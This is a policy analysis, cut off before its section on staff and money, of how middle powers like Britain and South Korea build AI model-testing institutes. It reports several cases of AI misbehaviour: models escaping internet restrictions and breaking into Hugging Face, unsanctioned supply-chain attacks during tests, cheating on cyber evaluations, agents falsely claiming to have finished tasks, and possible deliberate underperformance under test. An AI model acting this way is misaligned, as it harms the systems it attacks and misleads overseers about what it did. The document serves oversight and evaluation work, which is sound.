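# How middle powers build credible AI safety capacity while losing researchers abroad

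## What a middle power is and what testing a frontier model requires

In AI policy, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no developer of frontier models but has influence as a market, a regulator or a regional leader. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, but they pose risks in every country that uses them. The South Korean or Canadian government, for example, has to decide whether its country's banks and ministries may depend on a system that someone else built, often with little information beyond what the developer chose to publish.

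South Korea, for example, has had a public institute for testing AI models since November 2024 and a general AI law in force since January 2026, but it is losing AI researchers to employers abroad. Whether such a country can test a foreign model itself and have others believe the result depends a good deal on what the test involves.

### Who counts as a middle power

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using 10²⁶ or more computing operations. The threshold comes from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, and the computing figures come from published third-party estimates. Each jurisdiction in the group has to govern models from companies it "cannot license or tax".

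Scholars of international relations have never agreed on whether a country is a middle power because of its military strength, its regional influence, its conduct in multilateral bodies or the way it describes itself in diplomacy. The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that economic test because it would drop countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Of the countries in their sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The resulting group is very mixed. On the composite index they use to check the sample, which covers economic, military, technical and diplomatic weight, France scores 8.15 and Kenya 3.42, so advice that suits one will often be useless to the other.

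The computing threshold also makes France and Canada borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold. One larger training run could take either country out of the middle-power group without making its government any better at testing a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Britain, also in the sample, is arguably harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. Britain therefore counts as a middle power only if laboratories are assigned to their owner's country. That seems right when the question is who decides on a release, although no other middle power has a laboratory of that rank in its capital.

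### How governments came to test models

Governments began building their own testing bodies in 2023. Britain set up a taskforce that April, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained promises of pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. In November Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there, and by the UK AI Security Institute's count, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. That institute grew out of the taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, and Japan followed early in 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments launched an international network of these bodies, and South Korea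 opened its institute that November. "Safety institute" has since become the general name for a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official title, though most of these bodies have no regulatory power.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers begin an evaluation by choosing a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks or evading human control. They have to work out who would misuse the model, what currently stops those people, and how skilled a model would have to be to remove that obstacle. This takes almost no computing power and perhaps a few weeks, but it requires people who know how real attacks fail, and some of what they know is classified. A country with good machine-learning engineers but no virologist with a security clearance may get stuck at this stage, before it has run any tests.

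The testers also need access to the model. If it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, they need only enough hardware to run it. If it is closed, they need the developer's consent, lawyers, a confidentiality agreement and secure systems for whatever the developer shares. The developer's servers then do most of the computing, and the developer sets the schedule.

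Testing also requires tasks. Testers can't ask a model to attack a real power station, so they build what *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls proxy tasks, such as a replica network to break into or a laboratory protocol with a planted error. Engineers and subject experts can spend months on a good set. They also have to keep it secret, because a developer that sees the tasks can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then rises without any change in the danger. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that both sides therefore need privacy, the developer for its model and the evaluator for its held-out test set.

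Tests of agents, models that act on their own over many steps, also need strong containment. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. On 1 October 2026 the institute described security changes it had made to its test environment and the work that remained. A newcomer that borrows Britain's tasks without comparable containment takes a real risk.

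Once the tasks exist, testers have to draw out the model's best performance, a process specialists call elicitation. Simply asking a question in a chat window tends to understate what the model can do. Testers rewrite prompts, connect the model to tools, write software that lets it plan and retry, and, where the developer allows it, train the model further on examples of the task. Much of this skill is learned through practice, and few people outside the big laboratories have it. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats state-of-the-art elicitation as the most demanding standard and offers a fallback, which is to set the alarm threshold low enough that a model scoring below it would still not be dangerous if it were somewhat more capable in the real world than in the test.

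Elicitation also uses most of the computing power, because testers have to repeat every task many times. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, 100 attempts measure that rate only to within about ten percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 attempts. If an ability appears once in a hundred attempts on average, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at all. Repetition does not help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes how a model might underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous capability. Apollo Research (2026), a London evaluation organisation, concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to deal with this.

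A model's test score means little without a comparison to human performance. Testers can give human experts the same tasks or run an uplift experiment, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Both methods require recruits with scarce skills, money to pay them, and weeks or months to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024, and were rapidly overtaking expert baselines. Once every new model beats the experts, the baseline no longer helps distinguish between models, and testers have to start again with harder tasks.

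For the tests described so far, testers want the model as unrestrained as possible. To test the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, they need those safeguards in place. People skilled at getting round such filters then try to get past them, and inside information makes them much faster. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given Britain's institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their filters, along with details of the architecture and documented vulnerabilities. A leak of that material would help attackers, which is presumably one reason developers share it with so few.

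Reporting requires the fewest resources, but a poor report can undermine all the earlier work. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading an evaluation like a laboratory paper, by asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. A reader in another country can do this only if the report gives the model version, the tools and the number of attempts. Testers must withhold some other details. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, does not publish all its results, because they often contain sensitive material. Kore and Dhawan note that it also does not declare any model safe.

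### Levels of access

How much of this a tester can do depends on the access the developer gives. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal signals and the ability to train the model further, and white-box access covers everything.

| Access | What testers can do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
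| Public interface | Query the released product within its usage limits | How the product treats ordinary users, and how easily its safeguards give way | The abilities behind the safeguards, or any danger before release |
| Pre-release | Query the model before launch, sometimes with its written reasoning | Dangerous behaviour while the developer can still act on it | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
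| Safeguards removed | Query a version without refusal training and with filters off | A closer estimate of the upper limit of dangerous ability | Hidden behaviour that no prompt happens to trigger |
| Full weights | Inspect, alter and retrain the model | Latent abilities, and signs of deliberate underperformance | How the developer uses and monitors the model in-house |

The access in the top and bottom rows is easy for a middle power to get. Anyone can buy a subscription, and anyone with the hardware can examine the internals of an open-weight model. The two rows between them require a developer's agreement, as does full access to a closed model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The evidence for the value of white-box testing comes from open models.

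Evaluators complain that the access they get is inconsistent and lasts days when it should last weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about one week. The Sonnet 4.5 testers included Britain's institute, whose good connections did not get it more time. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing test sets and find the obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack the time to design new tasks or rerun the ones that failed.

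Even with more time to test the finished model, outside testers would miss some problems. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. This is why there has been a recent push for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work within the company.

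*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two assessments by outside groups. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an American non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and a second group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a longer stay at OpenAI, in which six people would have limited access for four months. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the company's pilot programme as apparently much more restrictive.

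These teams are very small. The METR result is mildly encouraging for a country short of researchers, since one person with deep access found things that outsiders querying the model could not have. It also means that an invitation from a developer to get that access may be harder to obtain than the researchers.

### Four tests of credibility

Even when a government carries out every step, whether others should believe its results depends on its access, competence and independence, and on whether anything happens when a model fails. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed in September, covers the first three in more detail. Its conditions were written for evaluators inside companies, but most of them also apply to a state institute.

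The access an institute needs depends on the claim it wants to make. It needs only the public interface to say that a chatbot gives Korean schoolchildren acceptable answers, but to say that a model cannot help to build a weapon, it needs a version without safeguards and enough weeks to test it hard. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, though no safety institute needs that much for every purpose.

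An institute with access to a model also needs the competence to test it. The think tank Brookings, in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), asked how anyone can ensure useful results now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. This takes staff who can do the elicitation and build the baselines, but part of the problem is beyond any institute for now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. A middle power can therefore expect to show more competence in hacking tests, where a break-in either works or fails, than in tests for loss of control, where the leading evaluators still disagree about what to measure.

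The letter says that, for an evaluator to be independent, developers should not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep editorial control, and the developer should be able to redact only for a limited time and on narrow grounds such as security or intellectual property. Current practice falls short of this. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what evaluators can publish. A state institute has the advantage of public funding. But it wants the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and the ministry above it may be courting that same developer for investment or promoting a domestic rival. Either pressure could lead the institute to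 soften a report.

The letter has much less on consequences. The signatories want evaluators to have a direct line to company boards and the right to publish, but none of their five conditions covers what a developer must do about a bad result. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Governments' own institutions have the same problem. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to act on what it finds. A modest consequence would meet the test, such as a developer repairing a filter before launch because of an institute's finding, or a finance ministry keeping a failed model out of its payment systems.

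## Britain's institute: a middle power that tests models before release

Britain has gone further than any other middle power in testing American models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A government in Seoul or Ottawa that wants the same access would need to know why the companies have kept agreeing to provide it.

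### How the institute got access

After Rishi Sunak obtained the developers' promises in 2023, his government had to hire people the companies would trust with an unreleased model. By February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford, hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun pre-release testing. By May, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that hiring from DeepMind and other leading labs helped build the companies' trust.

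An agreement with the United States also helped. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. They worked together on the pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. A developer already working with the American institute could presumably include the British one with little extra effort.

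The UK AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in government funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of national computing. This computing probably matters most for the institute's own research and its tests of open-weight models. In 2026 the institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

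The institute can also offer developers national security expertise in return. Granados Hernández notes that state institutes can draw on national security information that developers do not have. The British institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, and its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its change of name in 2025 gave this security work more prominence. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

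OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have agreements with the institute, and Microsoft's dates from May 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the work also includes testing the company's own frontier models, and that Microsoft signed an agreement with the US center, CAISI, at the same time. The institute's announcement does not mention a minimum period of access or any duty on Microsoft to act on the testers' findings.

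### Pay, recruitment and departures

An ordinary civil service salary would not attract many of these people, so the institute pays them a supplement. A job advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, lists total pay from £65,000 at the lowest level to £145,000 at the highest. The top figure consists of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The government also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, about £20,000 at that level. By comparison, The Alan Turing Institute, another British research body, offered between £45,505 and £51,465 in June 2026 for a post in its offensive security unit.

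Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the UK AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector. Its main attraction is work that few other employers can offer. It promises recruits pre-release access to several frontier models, ample computing, the chance to publish and freedom from product deadlines. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but its policy staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts also require security vetting. The lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten, so a researcher who has just arrived from abroad may have to wait before seeing the most sensitive material.

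Some staff come on secondment or as consultants, so specialists can work for the government for a while without giving up a career elsewhere. London makes such moves easier. DeepMind and Apollo Research are there, and Granados Hernández reports that British technology start-ups had raised over $14.5 billion in venture capital by the time she wrote in 2026, more than those in all the other major European markets combined. People can move between a laboratory and the institute without moving house.

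The institute does lose people. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, and it was advertising for a research director in autumn 2026. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set the institute up, is founding a company in San Francisco. These few departures do not establish a rate of loss, and senior people leave every research organisation, but they do show that Britain has the same problem as other middle powers. Britain seems to cope because it can replace people from a large local supply. Each departure would do much more harm in a country without that supply.

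### The cyber tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5

The AI Security Institute is best known for testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous to release to the public. Within a week, the institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test.

In the simpler kind of test, called capture-the-flag, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many skills.

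The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

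The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported two further results soon afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos completed it in six of ten, and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

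One success proves that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent, and six in ten with a rate from about 31 to 83 percent. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that the newer Mythos was better at this attack than GPT-5.5.

The simulations were also easier than most real targets. The testers gave each model a foothold inside the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the protective software that companies often have, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Granados Hernández goes further, writing that the institute warned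 Mythos "could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure". On the other hand, the models were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of them.

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends and nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. For most tasks, the institute had relied on experts' estimates of the time required rather than timing anyone. It is now building harder simulations with active defenders.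 A team that had built its first set of tasks in 2025 and then lost its engineers would now have little useful to report about either model.

### How far others can believe the results

Britain's institute has better access to models than almost any other government body, but developers choose which models and versions to submit, and for how long. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this arrangement, which depends on seeing the most advanced models before release, "has been under threat".

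The institute's competence is easier to defend. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models by Granados Hernández's count, and evaluators elsewhere use Inspect, its free testing software. It also discloses its difficulties. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes any raw score harder to interpret. During a routine cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on. This was a serious containment failure, and it later forced the institute to tighten its own security. The institute published an incident report and then an analysis of why the model had behaved as it did. Outsiders have more reason to trust a tester that does this than one with no recorded accidents.

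The institute's independence is open to question, though none of the objections seems decisive. The state funds the institute, but some of the companies it tests support its Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names two of them, and Computer Weekly also lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project's total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026. The money supports research projects, not evaluations, so the conflict is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with a developer. The institute's published findings are better evidence about its independence. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6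 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It published this unfavourable result even though it will want access to OpenAI's next model.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that such reorganisations take a year, or about three generations of frontier models. Being near the prime minister should help the institute's findings reach someone who can act on them, but it may also make awkward findings easier to suppress. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee also complained that its July request to meet the institute went unconfirmed for almost two months.

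The institute cannot delay a release or order a repair, but developers have acted on its findings. According to Granados Hernández, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before launch. This is the clearest documented case of a middle power's testers changing a frontier model. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models.

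The GPT-5 case meets the modest standard of a developer fixing a problem because an institute found it, but it was an easy case. OpenAI had good reason to want those vulnerabilities fixed, and could fix them without giving up the launch. It would be harder if the institute found a danger that the developer could remove only by withholding a profitable model. Britain could then try to persuade the developer or publicize the danger, but the developer could ignore both.

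### Brad Smith's case for British leadership

In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that Britain should lead the development of global AI safety rules. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the three measures Smith proposed in a BBC interview. AI systems that control autonomous devices or critical infrastructure would have an emergency brake. Companies would be legally required to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into the victims' systems. The third, which Smith considered the most important, concerned whether government evaluators should approve frontier models before release, as inspectors already certify aircraft and milk.

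Smith chose Britain because he thinks its institute has the world's strongest technical ability to test models. He added that people in Washington view London differently from Brussels. In July he had already criticised the American alternative, telling Fortune that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*).

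Smith is not a neutral judge. The institute tests Microsoft's models, Microsoft contributes to the Alignment Project, and Sunak, whose government founded the institute, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Smith mentioned those advisory roles when he interviewed Sunak on his podcast, *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*. Yet compulsory approval would bind Microsoft too, and people with less at stake share his opinion of the institute's skill. Granados Hernández quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, as calling the government institute's work "world-leading".

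The trouble with the proposal is that Britain's technical ability depends on access to American models, which the American government could make much harder to get. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Constantin reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models. It could presumably also ask a company not to send its next model to London. Chatham House warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. Bradley is more confident. He calls the partnership with Washington "very robust" and attributes this to Britain's membership of Five Eyes, its intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

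Bradley may well be right about the partnership as it stands, but Smith's plan would change it. The US government probably tolerates Britain's tests partly because Britain cannot block a release. If Britain gave its institute that power, American officials might start to see Britain as they see the EU, and developers would have a reason to submit less to the institute voluntarily. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. British ministers are also careful about this. When Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced in April 2026 that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, she said nobody should take this as weakening the relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

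### What another state could copy

The pay system is probably the easiest part to copy. A government can exempt a hundred technical posts from its normal salary scale and nationality rules without building anything, and £66 million a year is affordable for an economy the size of South Korea's or Canada's. Much of the software is free. Besides Inspect, the institute has released a library of ready-made evaluations and, in June 2026, parts of the engineering system behind its own tests. A new institute could use these tools on open-weight models straight away, but would still need its own secret tasks and secure test environment.

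Other advantages come from Britain's history and location. London has DeepMind, and no government can quickly build up a city with a similar company. Britain also belongs to Five Eyes, as do Canada and Australia, but South Korea and Japan do not. Britain benefited from asking early too, because few other governments wanted access to models in 2023 and developers could easily agree to one request. They might be much less willing to accept twenty separate tests of the same model. Other countries can avoid part of this problem by working with Britain. The institute made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. But the Australian agreement covers best practice and research findings, while Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States also covered access to models.

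A country that starts late also faces a circular problem. Researchers accept lower pay at Britain's institute partly because they can work on unreleased models, and developers share those models partly because they respect the researchers. A country with neither the researchers nor the access has to start by offering developers something else they want. The best option may be knowledge they cannot get elsewhere, such as what the country's security services have learned about the people attacking its networks.

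## South Korea's institute: 42 models tested, none before release

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, a year after Britain and the United States announced theirs. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models, a lot for a small body, but all were already public. It has therefore had no chance to find faults that a developer could repair before launch, as Britain's institute did with OpenAI's GPT-5.

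### How the institute began and what it does

The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the institute on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It placed the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research organisation. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum the same day to form a consortium around it. They planned to work together on safety frameworks, technical methods and research into international rules. The institute can seek expertise it lacks from the consortium, although a memorandum of this kind does not normally oblige members to lend staff.

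The institute has a wide remit. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists risks that include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The institute also builds test sets and tools. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* adds other duties, including studying foreign regulation, helping to draft summit agreements, and assessing how AI affects employment and the environment. The institute also looks for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and advises companies on foreign certification.

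Some of the institute's output involves no testing. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report in March. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) describes a Korean guide to the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the institute released in July. Korean developers that want to sell in Europe probably need the guide more than they need another benchmark.

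At the institute's opening, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would help Korean AI companies reduce the risks that hold back their competitiveness abroad. Companies may well want that help, but this advisory role gives outsiders a reason to discount a good test result for a Korean model.

The institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed Korea's AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024, though the OECD lists it among the bodies that the Act establishes. The Act took effect in January 2026, but the institute is still a subsidiary of ETRI and cannot regulate anyone. Kim Myung-joo said in a November interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), that the institute neither licenses nor stops releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

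### The 42 evaluations

In May 2026 the institute published a list of the 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the list gave little more than the models' names and the subjects of the tests. In August the ministry cited the same total and confirmed to Money Today that none of the evaluations had taken place before release (*Can't verify safety before launch?*).

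The institute tested 42 models in 16 months, or about one every 12 days. The testers may have worked on several at once, which would have given them longer on each. But a handful of people cannot have designed new tasks for each model, recruited human experts for comparison and spent weeks drawing out its best performance. They probably relied mainly on ready-made test sets, which are reasonable for surveying the models Koreans already use but poor for finding the upper limit of what a new model can do.

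The institute seems to be moving towards harder tests. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), based on a visit in the autumn, describes tests of the latest models for cyber, national security and agent risks. Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that set questions no longer show what an agent will do, so testers have to watch it use tools and finish a job in a simulated environment. In hacking tests, this means following the model from finding a weakness to reaching its target, as Britain's institute does with its simulated corporate network. Kim also acknowledged that such tests take longer, need many repetitions and cost more to run.

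Money Today blames the lack of pre-release tests on South Korea having no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models. It contrasts this with the United States, where five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) submit models to CAISI before launch. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce a similar arrangement. But the lack of a law cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain has no such law either and gets unreleased models by agreement.

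The lack of testing before release is harder to excuse for Korean models. OpenAI can ignore a request from Seoul with few consequences, but the science ministry runs a competition to build a national foundation model and could presumably make early testing a condition of support. The institute has carried out safety evaluations for that project. According to 김, it has also taken part in checks at Kakao, the company behind South Korea's main messaging app, and at the National Assembly before they adopted AI. These checks are valuable and could lead an organisation to limit what a system may do, but they can come months after a model's public release.

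### Kakao's Kanana

The institute's best-known evaluation is of Kanana Essence 1.5, a Kakao model that handles other media as well as text. When the ministry announced the results on 29 December 2025, it called this the country's first AI safety evaluation. The institute's own list goes back to January 2025, so the ministry seems to have meant the first evaluation that the government made public. The institute worked with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and certification body, and used Korean evaluation tools.

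MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. MLex does not give the scores, so readers cannot tell whether Kanana was safe or merely safer than two weak competitors, or whether the gap was large enough to matter.

The two comparison models, Mistral 0.3 and Llama 3.1, were old. They came out in May and July 2024, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each replaced their best models several times. The choice is defensible because both are open-weight models that a Korean company might use instead of Kanana. But beating them doesn't show how Kanana compares with the chatbots that most Koreans had on their phones by then.

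It is also weak evidence of whether the institute could judge a frontier model. Safety benchmarks usually measure how often a model refuses a harmful request or gives an offensive or biased answer. For a model too weak to help much with a weapon or a break-in, those measures may cover most of what matters. Testers of a much stronger model must also find out what it could do if someone got past the refusals, which takes the slower and more expensive work that Britain does. The ministry presented the Kanana evaluation as part of an effort to develop this capability, and it is fairer to judge it as practice.

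### The decision to publish more

In June 2026 the institute decided to publish its results more fully, and on 15 June it released a detailed report on tests it had run with Singapore's institute earlier in the year. The testers gave AI agents ordinary office instructions and watched how they handled sensitive data. Even with no attacker involved, agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have left alone. Agents that did the job well were often still careless with the data. Some agents also claimed to have finished a task without running the tool it required.

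This is more useful than the Kanana result. A bank or ministry that plans to give an agent access to its files learns about a kind of failure that no refusal test would reveal. But the report labels the models A, B and C, so neither can find out whether its supplier's model showed this failure.

Kim Myung-joo said the institute would now publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused, and that it might hide some names at a company's request. This gives developers a veto that the institute does not need to offer for every model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026, it published the results under the model's name. Korea's institute could start by naming open-weight models like this one and withhold names only when a developer has shared confidential information.

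The institute may have had another reason for its earlier secrecy. People in the industry suggested to 이 that it was reluctant to expose the gap between the leading foreign models and those in the government's national project. This is speculation, but the institute does have an incentive to hide the gap, because the ministry that oversees it also promotes the Korean models.

### The ministry's claim about other governments

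The ministry gave a more flattering account in August, telling Money Today that governments and public bodies had very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the results. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, while Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia never had.

The two joint projects are presumably the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. If so, the count leaves out most of what Britain has published since, including its results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Money Today described a British test of an OpenAI model on a 32-step simulated network in the same article. CAISI had also published its July report on GLM-5.2 before the ministry made its claim.

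The ministry could fairly have distinguished these reports, which mostly cover one danger, such as hacking, from the Kanana evaluation, which covered safety more broadly, but it did not. Its claim holds up better for the other countries it named. Singapore, for example, has published joint work with Korea, but without naming the models. So South Korea may well publish more than most middle powers, but much less than Britain. Britain has also kept publishing since August. In October the UK AI Security Institute reported on whether leading coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

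### Staff and money

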